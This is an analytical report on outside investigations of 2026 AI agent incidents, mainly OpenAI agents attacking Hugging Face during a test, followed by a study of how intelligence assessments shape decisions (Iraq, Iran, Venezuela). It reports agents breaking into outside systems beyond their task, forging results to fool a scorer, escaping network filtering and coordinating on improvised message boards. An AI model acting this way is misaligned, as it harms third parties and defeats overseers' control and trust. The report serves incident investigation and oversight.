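Willison (2026), a software developer, reviewed Hugging Face's timeline on 28 July and called it extremely detailed. The company had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, according to an extract quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. These records were enough to show how the agents got in and where they went, but they were much weaker evidence of why the agents acted as they did.

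Fortune (2026) drew on that evidence in late July to suggest that the models were looking for test answers and might not have considered this cheating. The agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI held, later showed that many knew the attack was outside their task. One agent decided the attack was malicious and refused to take part.

### The terms of the outside review

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to an investigation by the non-profits METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access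 to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators concentrated on the last week. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

The review left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the takeover of some of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well OpenAI had investigated and whether its planned repairs would help. Ending on 13 July made sense for a study of the attack, since Hugging Face cut off the agents' access that day. But because the topics were also restricted, nobody from outside examined why the on-call staff had let the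 run continue on 27 June, which was within the agreed period.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. It limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in their private report. The investigators wrote that, apart from omissions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They admitted that worry about discouraging other labs from inviting outsiders in had affected their judgement when they drafted the report and negotiated redactions. They stood by their findings, but readers have to take their word that this worry did not affect the tone.

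The two reports, published simultaneously, were also only a limited check on each other. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report and did not verify its claims. OpenAI had read several drafts of the investigators' report and said their work had informed its own analysis. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate OpenAI's findings, but OpenAI had hired it to assist its lawyers.

### How the findings changed

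The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. On that first visit, they started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and later received another 200. The full record of the message board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they said they could not draw confident conclusions.

The investigators then proposed a broader search for data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing data because collecting more would take time, and the investigators agreed on condition that they could describe the gaps. On the second visit, they tested how large those gaps were. They took a random sample of messages, identified 15 that concerned Hugging Face and looked for the agent that had written each one, but found only three of these agents. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the agents' activity.

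OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the message board during the attack period. This time they traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that sent them, and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

With the fuller record, the investigators established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained results that agents had forged while practising ways to deceive the program that scored their test. An earlier search for deception had missed these forgeries. The ones they found were small and obvious, and the agents seemed to be trying to fool the scorer, not people. Still, reviewers who stopped after two days would have overestimated how reliable the transcripts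 were.

Early accounts of the attack emphasised stolen test answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. They used a model to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour. The model classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer and 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents. The investigators had not checked these classifications carefully, and the two motives overlap, so the figures support a change of emphasis more than a new explanation.

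Hugging Face and OpenAI also revised their accounts as they learned more. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that an edit replaced a strong statement about answer keys with a weaker one about apparent connections. He argues that such changes are healthy if they are dated and explained. A joint body should also date and explain its revisions, partly because readers may already have acted on the earlier version.

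### What changed afterwards

The table below separates the incident's influence from that of the outside review. "Documented" means the decision-maker cited the event as a reason or the decision directly addresses it. "Plausible" means the timing fits and the decision-maker probably knew of the event. "Mere sequence" means only that the decision came after the event.

| Decision | Influence of the incident | Influence of the outside review |
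|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops ExploitGym and locks away the research model, 20–25 July | Documented | None, because the review had not begun |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause and new safety rules, August | Plausible, and probably strong | Plausible |
| OpenAI's published repair plan, 26 August | Documented | Plausible |
| EU requests for information | Documented for the October requests | Mere sequence |
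| Congressional letters about the break-in | Documented | Mere sequence |
| Rewriting of the FRONTIER Act and the new House caucus | Plausible | Mere sequence |

OpenAI took emergency measures before it agreed to the outside review. It stopped the tests on 20 July, halted all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July, and agreed to the review four days later.

It is harder to tell whether the investigation led to the August measures. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it intended to release. It also promised to rewrite its safety rules. The investigators had sent it four versions of their report by then, so their work may have contributed. But the company already knew what its agents had done, and it had another reason for caution because it was preparing a more capable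 model, Astra.

OpenAI's repair plan of 26 August covers stronger isolation, monitoring of agents' reasoning, changes to training and a more centralised incident response. OpenAI says that the outside assessment informed its analysis, which is good evidence that it used the findings. It does not say which measure it would have left out without the assessment. Much of the plan probably did not come from the investigators' advice, because their terms of reference did not cover assessing OpenAI's repairs.

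OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after an agent in a training run got past network filtering. OpenAI was responding to a new incident, so the pause isn't evidence that the July review influenced anyone. The breach also suggests that the August repairs were incomplete, although they may have helped OpenAI respond faster.

The break-in clearly prompted the congressional letters about it, but the bills had other causes too. The House caucus and Representative Trahan's work on the FRONTIER Act came after dozens of reported incidents, and there is no public evidence that either relied on the METR and Redwood findings.

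### The European inquiry

The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, three days after the two reports appeared. One set concerned the security, external evaluation and monitoring of advanced models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission did not name the companies that received it.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission had asked both companies in October about the breakouts, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the AI Office sent its requests on the advice of its panel of scientific experts, which met on 9 October. If so, this would be a rare case of an expert body influencing an official decision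 about AI incidents. However, the Punto Informatico article describes the requests in almost the same words that Mondaq uses for the August requests. If they are the same requests, the panel's October advice cannot have prompted them.

Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* relays a Euronews report that the EU found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. The report describes the Commission's dissatisfaction, not a formal finding that either company had broken the law. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had only requested information and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings in December or January.

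The companies may argue that the Act does not apply. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute its reach, since it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official answered that the Act applies if a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

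The official's reading makes practical sense, because a victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model is on sale. Its legal basis is less certain, and even under this reading the EU could not ask about a dangerous test until an escape had occurred. If a court rejects the reading, the AI Office may lose access to the records that explain most control incidents.

### Anthropic, Medicare and a pair of matching accounts

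Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs, apparently because of the Hugging Face incident, and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' production systems. It disclosed them on 30 July. According to Hardwareluxx, the models used the tests' open internet connection to get in through weak passwords or services that required no login. OpenAI's public disclosure may therefore have led Anthropic to discover its own incidents, a benefit separate from the changes OpenAI itself made.

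Anthropic's search was a useful but incomplete guide to what its agents had done. It missed the visa application in May, perhaps because the search covered a different kind of test. The figure of three incidents in 140,000 runs therefore does not give the incident rate for Anthropic's agents in general.

Some of Anthropic's incidents also involved an evaluation contractor that it shared with other labs. Each lab would know only about its own tests. Anthropic could describe the misunderstanding in its tests, but it had no authority to inspect those of other labs. The contractor would know how it had set up the network for every client, so a joint body could ask it for all of the configurations at once and warn the other clients before finishing its report on the first incident.

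OpenAI did not notify Australia of the June intrusion into Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, until 84 days after it happened. A rapid government review followed, and in November the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations. The review plausibly influenced what the government did, but acceptance alone doesn't establish this, and the review's effect on later intrusions is unknown.

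The Australian review had an advantage over the one at OpenAI because the government was responsible for the systems the agent had entered and could act on recommendations about them without another party's consent. The government had no such control over the lab. A review for the victim can improve passwords, monitoring and emergency plans, but it needs the developer's help to explain the agent's behaviour and the developer's agreement to change it.

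Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, and Trajectory Labs published paired accounts of one event, so readers can check whether the two agree about the dates and the cause. This approach needs no new institution and preserves differences that a single agreed text might hide. But someone still has to resolve those differences, and a second account does not supply evidence that neither organisation kept.

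### What investigators need to reconstruct an incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups: the system (such as its training), the context (such as its instructions and surroundings), and errors in the agent's reasoning. The Hugging Face case had causes of all three kinds. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate. The agents shared a package store, and many had impossible tasks (the ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the targets were impossible). The agents also misunderstood how OpenAI would score them.

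Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without completing the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face partly because of this belief, though as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Investigators could not have learned this from Hugging Face's logs. They needed the agents' recorded reasoning to see what the agents believed, and details of the test to see that the belief was wrong.

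Investigators need four kinds of evidence to reconstruct an incident. Activity logs show what the agent did and when. System details include the model version, its training, its tools and the safeguards in force. The agent's recorded reasoning helps distinguish a deliberate breach from a mistake, although it may not fully reflect how the model reached its decision. Finally, investigators need a way to trace the agent to its operator, since otherwise they may not know whom to ask for the other evidence.

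METR argues that a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR expects this to take weeks or months. Investigators in the OpenAI review could not attempt it. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, so they could not test whether it would repeat the behaviour. Locking the model away was a sensible emergency measure, but a later investigation would need supervised access to it.

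Even good records may be too long for people to read. Many transcripts in the OpenAI case ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them. It made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. That model was itself under investigation, because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident they would have noticed. A joint body should have a model from another developer repeat at least part of the analysis.

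### What short retention destroys

Labs have reasons to delete records quickly, including cost and privacy, but many incidents come to light slowly. If labs kept their agents' transcripts for only 30 days, the transcript of Anthropic's May visa application would have been gone for months when the company found the incident. The Medicare records would have been deleted about eight weeks before OpenAI notified Australia. With a 90-day limit, Australian investigators would have had six days to ask for them.

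If the victim's logs were all that survived, investigators could still recommend better passwords, but they might never learn whether the lab needed to change its training or only its network.

OpenAI accidentally lost some evidence because its test machines sometimes reset and erased records of recent activity. The investigators were missing an estimated 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the message board. The transcripts did not record when individual actions took place, so the investigators estimated most times from clues such as clock readings. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to alter it. The investigators thought serious tampering unlikely but could not rule it out. Labs should therefore store logs where agents cannot reach them and preserve a copy at the first serious alert.

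### The German wiki

Attribution was fairly easy at Hugging Face because both companies found the same login keys. It was harder at DseWiki, a site where German software developers share information. Four researchers reported in September that agents had used the site as a message board between 11 May and 2 July. They counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages and attributed them to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026).

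The agents identified themselves as OpenAI systems, which is weak evidence because any program can write "OpenAI" on a public page. The attribution is much stronger because the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report on the episode. OpenAI's researchers also told METR and Redwood that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May, which is consistent with the agents' behaviour.

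Other details remain unsettled. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports about 18,000 messages and says the agents were allowed to read the site but not write on it. The number of agents is uncertain too if it is based on the names they used, because one agent can use several. OpenAI's records could settle both questions. The Commission has OpenAI's report but would not say when it arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported the episode before the researchers made it public.

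A signed identifier on an agent's requests would let a site's owner check with the operator without relying on what the agent wrote. It would not help if the agent removed the identifier or acted through a stolen account, as the agents at Hugging Face did, so investigators would still need the operator's logs.

After the wiki episode, OpenAI decided to develop standards for when and how to disclose such incidents, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The researchers' publication plausibly influenced that decision, though OpenAI was already under pressure over Hugging Face. The researchers had no access to the company and relied on what the agents had left on a public website, which is much more evidence than outsiders have in most incidents.

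### Access, scope and speed

The investigators at OpenAI improved their access by testing how much activity was missing from their data. OpenAI repeated the test, and after both results showed that most of the activity was missing, it supplied far more data. The investigators could also publish the limitation, which gave OpenAI a reason to fix it. But they depended on OpenAI's cooperation throughout, and a less willing lab could have accepted an incomplete report.

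Limited scope was harder to fix. More transcripts made the account of the agents' behaviour much better, but no number of them would have shown whether managers had ignored warnings, because the investigators had agreed not to examine that. Anthropic decided for itself where to search. The Australian review could examine the government's systems, but the developer held the information needed to explain the agent's behaviour. None of these investigations covered every step from training to harm.

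The review at OpenAI took four weeks from agreement to publication. That is fast for an investigation of this size but too slow for emergency decisions, which OpenAI had made before the review began. OpenAI saw the first draft within days, while Hugging Face's users, the EU and Congress had to wait for the published report. A joint body could first issue a short factual notice that marks which claims are likely to change, as long as it did not let that notice become the official explanation.

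Four cases cannot show that such investigations generally change decisions. These are accounts that people chose to publish, and investigations that failed or that a lab kept private are missing. The cases are also connected, since the Hugging Face incident seems to have prompted Anthropic's search and OpenAI was responsible for two of the intrusions. Serious incidents usually lead to some reform even without a formal assessment. If 90% of them did, and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing reform after all four would still be about 66% (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

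## When do decision-makers act on a joint intelligence assessment?

Leaders often receive an intelligence assessment after they have more or less made up their minds, much as OpenAI had stopped its tests before the outside investigators arrived. Some assessments still change decisions. Researchers have tried to explain why only some do by looking at either the qualities of the assessment or the reader's beliefs and political position.

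### Relevance, credibility and legitimacy

David Cash, William Clark, Ronald Mitchell and colleagues studied assessments of environmental problems such as acid rain and climate change. In a widely used explanation, they argued in 2003 that these assessments influence policy when their audience considers them relevant, credible and legitimate. An assessment is relevant if it bears on a choice the reader faces, credible if the reader trusts its evidence and reasoning, and legitimate if the people affected believe that those who wrote it were unbiased and took their interests into account.

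In the early 1990s, European governments had to decide how much each country should cut the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain. A research institute in Austria, with members from both sides of the Cold War, had built a computer model that estimated where each country's pollution landed and what it would cost to reduce it. Negotiators used the model in drafting their 1994 agreement. It gave them estimates they needed for their decision, and neither East nor West could easily dismiss it as the other side's work.

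These qualities can conflict. If the lab's engineers help write the report on the weekend break-in, it will probably get the technical details right, but the hacked software company may not trust it. The theory also risks being circular. People tend to find welcome conclusions more credible, so asking leaders whether they trusted an assessment may reveal only whether they liked it.

### Leaders with their own information

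Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst who studies the profession, argues that analysis of broad strategic questions has little influence on American foreign policy because policymakers assess the situation themselves when they make a decision. The analysts are therefore duplicating a step. They add little when they agree with the policymaker, who will usually prefer his or her own interpretation if they disagree.

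That preference is sometimes reasonable. The War on the Rocks commentary *When the world's at stake* points out that senior policymakers have often risen because of their good judgement and know foreign leaders personally, while the anonymous analyst may be in their mid-20s.

The political scientist Robert Jervis emphasized that presidents need to believe in a policy they have chosen, so that they can persuade others and persist when it runs into trouble. Analysts mostly supply doubts, which makes them unwelcome even when they are right. Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a summary of Jervis's 2010 article, notes that presidents of all political leanings have had this problem.

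A leader can also take an unfavourable assessment seriously and still go ahead with a policy. Suppose two presidents will each adopt a policy only if they think its chance of success is above 60%. One is 90% confident that it will succeed and the other is 70% confident. Both then receive an unfavourable assessment. They know their analysts are three times as likely to write one when a policy is going to fail as when it is going to succeed. The first president's confidence should fall to 75% and the second's to about 44%, so only the second drops the policy. If the analysts had a better record, and an unfavourable assessment were ten times as likely before a failure, the first president's confidence should fall to about 47% and both would drop the policy.

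Now suppose that both presidents have promised the policy on television, and backing down would be so embarrassing that they would go ahead with any chance of success above 40%. The original assessment would not stop either of them. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests why the same assessment might change one leader's decision and not another's, and why it helps to deliver the assessment before leaders commit themselves in public.

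An American estimate on Yugoslavia partly fits Marrin's argument. In October 1990, the National Intelligence Council predicted that the country's federal system would collapse within a year and that severe ethnic conflict would follow. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, calls the forecast remarkably accurate but says it had little impact. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, and Lawrence Eagleburger, the deputy secretary of state, considered themselves experts on Yugoslavia and were reluctant to accept the forecast.

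Gregory Treverton and Renanah Miles, who examined the case in 2015, also found problems with the estimate's relevance to officials. Officials were preoccupied with the Soviet Union, and the analysts had told them that the United States could do little to hold Yugoslavia together. An official who believed the estimate might still reasonably have decided not to act on it.

### When leaders put pressure on the assessors

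Leaders can ignore an assessment, so it is puzzling that some take the risk of trying to change it. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) calls ignoring an assessment neglect, which includes picking out only the agreeable parts. Trying to change it is politicisation, which can be direct, when leaders reward or threaten analysts, or indirect, when they let analysts know what answer they hope for. Rovner also describes "excessive harmony", in which leaders and analysts are unwilling to challenge each other's beliefs.

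Rovner attributes politicisation to domestic politics. Secret intelligence is unusually persuasive because outsiders assume that the government knows more than it can reveal. A leader trying to sell a disputed policy therefore wants the agencies' visible support, preferably without their caveats. Politicisation, he argues, requires two conditions. The leader must have publicly committed to a policy, and there must be a group that might turn against it and could damage the leader politically, such as voters, the legislature or the leader's own party. When nobody is paying attention, leaders can more easily neglect the intelligence.

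President Johnson's handling of intelligence on Vietnam went through both stages. In early 1964, only 37% of Americans paid more than fleeting attention to Vietnam, and the administration could ignore its more pessimistic analysts. By 1967, the war was a major public controversy. That autumn, after a dispute with the military over the size of the enemy's forces, the CIA agreed to leave part-time militias out of the total, which made the war appear to be going better.

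The explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | When an assessment is most likely to change a decision | What happens to an unwelcome assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and colleagues | The reader faces a choice and trusts both the evidence and the process | It can still have influence if it meets these conditions |
| Marrin | The leader has no firm view and little information of their own | The leader prefers their own interpretation |
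| Jervis | The leader does not yet need to defend a policy | The leader discounts it |
| Rovner | The leader has not made a public commitment | Neglect if the issue is obscure, pressure if it is public and contested |

### How close should assessors be to policymakers?

In 1949, Sherman Kent argued that analysts should be close enough to policymakers to know what they need, but separate enough to remain objective. Willmoore Kendall, another early intelligence scholar, attacked this view the same year. According to *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* (Davis, 1992), Kendall thought analysts could hardly inform decisions if they avoided domestic politics. He also wanted them to pay more attention to what American policy could influence, which the Yugoslavia estimate later did too little.

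Most policymakers seem to agree with Kendall. The policymakers in CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), an anthology of articles and interviews, wanted regular contact with analysts and had less use for general, routine reports. fp21, a foreign policy reform group, favours more permanent ties between analysts and policy officials.

Supporters of close contact do not think that analysts should become advocates. Davis (1995), in *Facts, Findings, Forecasts, and Fortune-telling*, gives the example of a president who wants to act against analysts' view of a country. He writes that the analysts should point out that success is unlikely, then offer insights that might improve the chances. This rule is sensible but hard to follow, because analysts who have spent months trying to help a policy succeed may start to overrate its chances.

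Britain has long accepted more contact between analysts and policymakers than the United States has. Policy officials sit on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), whereas the CIA has its headquarters outside Washington and encourages detachment. Sir Rodric Braithwaite, a former chair of the JIC, warned that analysts can lose their objectivity in the excitement of the "magic circle" around senior policymakers.

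Rovner compared Britain and the United States before the Iraq war, along with earlier American cases, and found that domestic politics explained politicisation better than organisational design did. If closeness to policymakers were the main cause, Britain should have suffered more from politicisation than the United States. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, also found that the agencies in both countries made very similar errors. The two cases are not independent, since the countries shared intelligence and Britain was partly following American policy. Still, the comparison gives little reason to think that more distance alone would have protected the assessors.

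### Iraq, 2002–03

In September 2002, Democratic senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, and the intelligence agencies finished it in about three weeks. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

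The sources on Iraq's weapons were weak. Much of the evidence for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had invented his story. American analysts had been unable to question him. The Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of the sources that seemed to support him a fabricator, but the drafters used that source's claims anyway. In Britain, Jervis recounts, MI6 found a description of glass spheres filled with poison gas credible, even though it noted that they were remarkably similar to a weapon in the film *The Rock*.

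Some American and British specialists objected to claims about Iraq's weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Energy Department's experts doubted a central part of the nuclear case, the claim that Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The classified US estimate recorded both dissents. The public version, released days later, omitted the State Department's broader objection and did not name the agencies that doubted the claim about the tubes. In London, Brian Jones, a defence intelligence specialist, objected in writing that the government's draft dossier was too certain about chemical weapons, but his superiors did not take his objection to the JIC.

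Few decision-makers read the American estimate closely. Congressional aides who looked after the classified copies told the *Washington Post* that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. A White House official said in 2003 that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, had read the whole document. Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, did read it, and he voted against authorising the war. He later wrote that the dissents had increased his doubts, although he also considered terrorist groups a more urgent threat.

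The Bush administration wanted to confront Iraq before the agencies completed their estimate on 1 October 2002, so the estimate cannot explain why. In July, the head of MI6 told Prime Minister Tony Blair, after a visit to Washington, that officials there now saw military action as inevitable. In August, Vice President Dick Cheney declared that there was no doubt Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The administration mainly needed the estimate to persuade legislators, and it may have influenced some of them, because Congress did not authorise force until ten days after the agencies completed it.

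Both governments used the assessments in public. In his foreword to the British dossier of September 2002, Blair wrote that intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Iraq Inquiry concluded that the JIC should have told him that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt. Six months before the dossier, the committee had described intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy".

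Other assessments of Iraq were much better but had less effect. The agencies in both countries correctly judged that Saddam Hussein had minimal ties to terrorists and that Iraq would be very hard to govern after him. According to Jervis, these judgements did not affect decision-makers in either government. The leaders publicised the mistaken judgements and disregarded the accurate ones, although both came from the same agencies and concerned the same war. The leaders' earlier decisions explain this quite well, while credibility in the sense of sound evidence cannot.

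The role of political pressure in the agencies' error about Iraq's weapons is less clear. Two official American inquiries found no analyst who had changed a judgement because of such pressure, but Rovner (2012) blames it for turning worst-case scenarios into flawed estimates. Both could be right, because analysts can respond to a general expectation without receiving an order. Many analysts also sincerely believed that Iraq had the weapons, as did some foreign services, so excessive harmony between analysts and policymakers probably explains part of the error.

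Jervis concluded from his study of the American agencies that by the end of 2002, officers knew war was coming whatever they wrote and had largely stopped doing serious, unbiased work. This could explain why the agencies did not revise their estimates in early 2003, when inspectors visited suspected sites and found no active programmes. It cannot explain the errors in the October 2002 estimate. Jervis offers it only as a possible explanation for Britain.

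### Iran, 2007

In December 2007, the Bush administration published the main judgements of an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. In the opening sentence, the intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. A footnote defined "weapons programme" as warhead design and secret work on uranium. Iran was still openly enriching uranium, which is often the hardest part of making a bomb, so the opening sentence sounded more reassuring than the full analysis.

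President Bush knew the assessment's contents before publication and disliked them. According to *Politicization and Advantage* (Warner, 2019), Bush thought the analysts had presented valid evidence in a way that exaggerated Iran's restraint while American diplomats were seeking international pressure on Iran. He ordered the assessment's release because he expected a leak and wanted time to limit the damage. He also wondered whether the agencies had overcorrected for their error on Iraq.

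Bush wrote in his memoirs that the estimate had constrained him, since he could not explain bombing the nuclear facilities of a country whose weapons programme his own agencies believed had stopped. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because Bush described the effect himself and resented it. But he may have exaggerated it. Earlier that year, he had declined to bomb a suspected reactor in Syria, partly because the agencies had little confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, so he might not have attacked Iran even without the estimate. The diplomatic damage was also limited, as the UN Security Council adopted further sanctions the following March.

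The case fits poorly with Marrin's argument because Bush had strong convictions and plenty of other advice. It also challenges Rovner's model. Bush had publicly committed himself to stopping Iran, and the policy was controversial, yet he published the estimate without making the agencies change it. The scandal over Iraq may have made interference too risky. However, Rovner claims only that pressure does not occur without these two conditions, not that they always lead to it.

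The Iran estimate seems to have affected what Bush could justify more than what he believed. The agencies' support in the Iraq estimate had helped him make a public case for war, and five years later their disagreement with him made such a case much harder. An assessment can therefore constrain a leader who rejects it, if the public or the legislature knows what it contains.

### Venezuela, 2025

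In March 2025, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to deport alleged members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He asserted that Venezuela's government was directing the gang. The first flights under the order left that month.

In a memorandum dated 7 April, the National Intelligence Council concluded that the Venezuelan government probably did not have a policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States. The FBI partly disagreed, because its analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate. The *New York Times* later obtained emails showing that Joe Kent, then chief of staff to the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had asked for the document to be rewritten so that opponents could not use it against her or the president. The council's analysts kept their main conclusion.

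The government released the memorandum in early May after a public records request. The memorandum contradicted the administration's case for the deportations (Associated Press, *Prewar US intel assessment found intervention in Iran wasn't likely to change*, 2026). About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. The timing does not prove her motive, but together with the emails it makes retaliation a plausible explanation.

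The first deportations came before the memorandum, and the administration did not change its policy in response to it. Both of Rovner's conditions were present, since the president had made a public claim and opponents were challenging it in court. As Rovner's model predicts, officials sought a more helpful text instead of ignoring the memorandum.

Opponents of the deportations now had an official document to cite. Warner describes a similar episode in 1969, when Senator J. William Fulbright complained that what the head of the CIA had told him privately about Soviet missiles did not sound like the defence secretary's public statements. Warner adds that policymakers and legislators can gain an advantage by accusing analysts of being political. A joint body may therefore be accused of bias by whichever side its findings hurt, so the accusation alone is not evidence that the body is politicised.

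### Iran, 2026

The council continued to write unwelcome assessments. In February 2026, it concluded that neither limited air strikes nor a longer campaign was likely to bring a new government to power in Iran, even if the attackers killed its leaders. Two people familiar with the classified assessment confirmed this to the Associated Press. The analysts saw no united opposition ready to take over and expected the establishment to preserve continuity if Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei died.

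The council finished its assessment about a week before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, according to LB.ua's *WP* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Washington Post*'s report. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, and in early March senior clerics chose his son to succeed him, which fits the council's forecast.

The public record does not show who read the assessment. The White House did not say whether Trump was briefed on it before he approved the war, according to the Greek news site Newsbomb. Gabbard warned before the war that killing Khamenei could bring a more extreme government to power and speed up work on nuclear weapons, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026). It is unclear whether that warning came from the council.

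There is no evidence that the assessment changed the decision to attack, but Trump may still have believed it. His administration said it aimed to destroy Iran's missiles and navy, end Iran's support for armed allies and prevent it from getting a nuclear weapon. A leader could accept that Iran's government would survive and still think that these aims justified a war. The assessment was harder to reconcile with Trump's own remarks, since he had also expressed a wish for regime change. A week was also very little time to reconsider an operation of that size.

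Mistrust of the intelligence agencies may have mattered too. Richard Goldberg, who worked at the National Security Council in Trump's first term, told the Associated Press that an assessment is "almost like an op-ed from the intelligence community". The agencies had failed to foresee how quickly the Afghan government would fall in 2021, and had wrongly expected Kyiv to fall quickly in 2022.

The 2025 dismissals evidently did not stop the council from contradicting the president's hopes. They may still have affected judgements that never leaked, but nobody outside the agencies can see whether analysts softened drafts or decided not to write them.

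### Being cited and changing a decision

From 1955, the CIA compiled quarterly lists of estimates that had contributed to national security policy. In one entry, which Riehle describes, the CIA credited a July 1958 estimate with helping in the development of a policy paper dated May 1958. He suggests that analysts must have briefed officials on a draft. This is likely, but the list would look the same if officials had already decided in May and then welcomed a July estimate that supported their decision.

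The easiest way to check whether an assessment shaped a decision or only helped to justify it is to look at the order of events. Bush's administration had argued for confronting Iraq before it had the 2002 estimate, so the estimate could help to justify that position but could not have created it. How leaders treat doubts is another clue. Leaders who are still deciding need to know how an assessment might be wrong, so removing its caveats suggests that they are trying to persuade others. The US and British governments both published a more certain case on Iraq than their analysts' evidence supported. A lab that quoted a joint body's reassuring conclusion but left out the body's low confidence in it would deserve the same suspicion.

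The best evidence that an assessment changed a decision is a leader who gives up something they wanted and cites the assessment as a reason, as Bush did over Iran. Leaders rarely say this publicly, so the known cases probably understate how much assessments influence decisions.

### What this predicts for an AI incident body

These cases suggest several predictions for a body such as the Super Intelligence Force, whose chair, Jay Clayton, is both the Director of National Intelligence and an adviser on AI policy. The predictions are inferred from military and foreign policy, and the Force has not yet published a judgement on an AI incident that could test them.

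Clayton's two roles should make the Force's assessments more relevant, because he knows which choices the president is considering. If the Force found that one contractor had wrongly connected several labs' test networks to the internet, officials would probably act quickly, because the finding would not conflict with any politician's commitments.

An incident that casts doubt on the Force's own advice would be harder to handle. Suppose the Force recommends voluntary reporting and the president announces the policy. A few months later, an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems, the lab tells nobody for six weeks, and analysts conclude that the warning would have come sooner under a mandatory rule. By then the president would be publicly committed to the policy, and Congress would be paying attention. Clayton would have to decide how prominently to publish a finding that his recommendation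 had failed.

Rovner notes that intelligence chiefs who help carry out a policy gain a personal stake in its success. Warner gives the extreme example of Yuri Andropov, who in 1979 was both head of the KGB and a member of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's main policymaking body. KGB intelligence supported his preference for intervening in Afghanistan. American officials face courts, journalists and an opposition party that Andropov did not, so his case illustrates the conflict of interest much better than it indicates how strong that conflict is likely to be in the United States.

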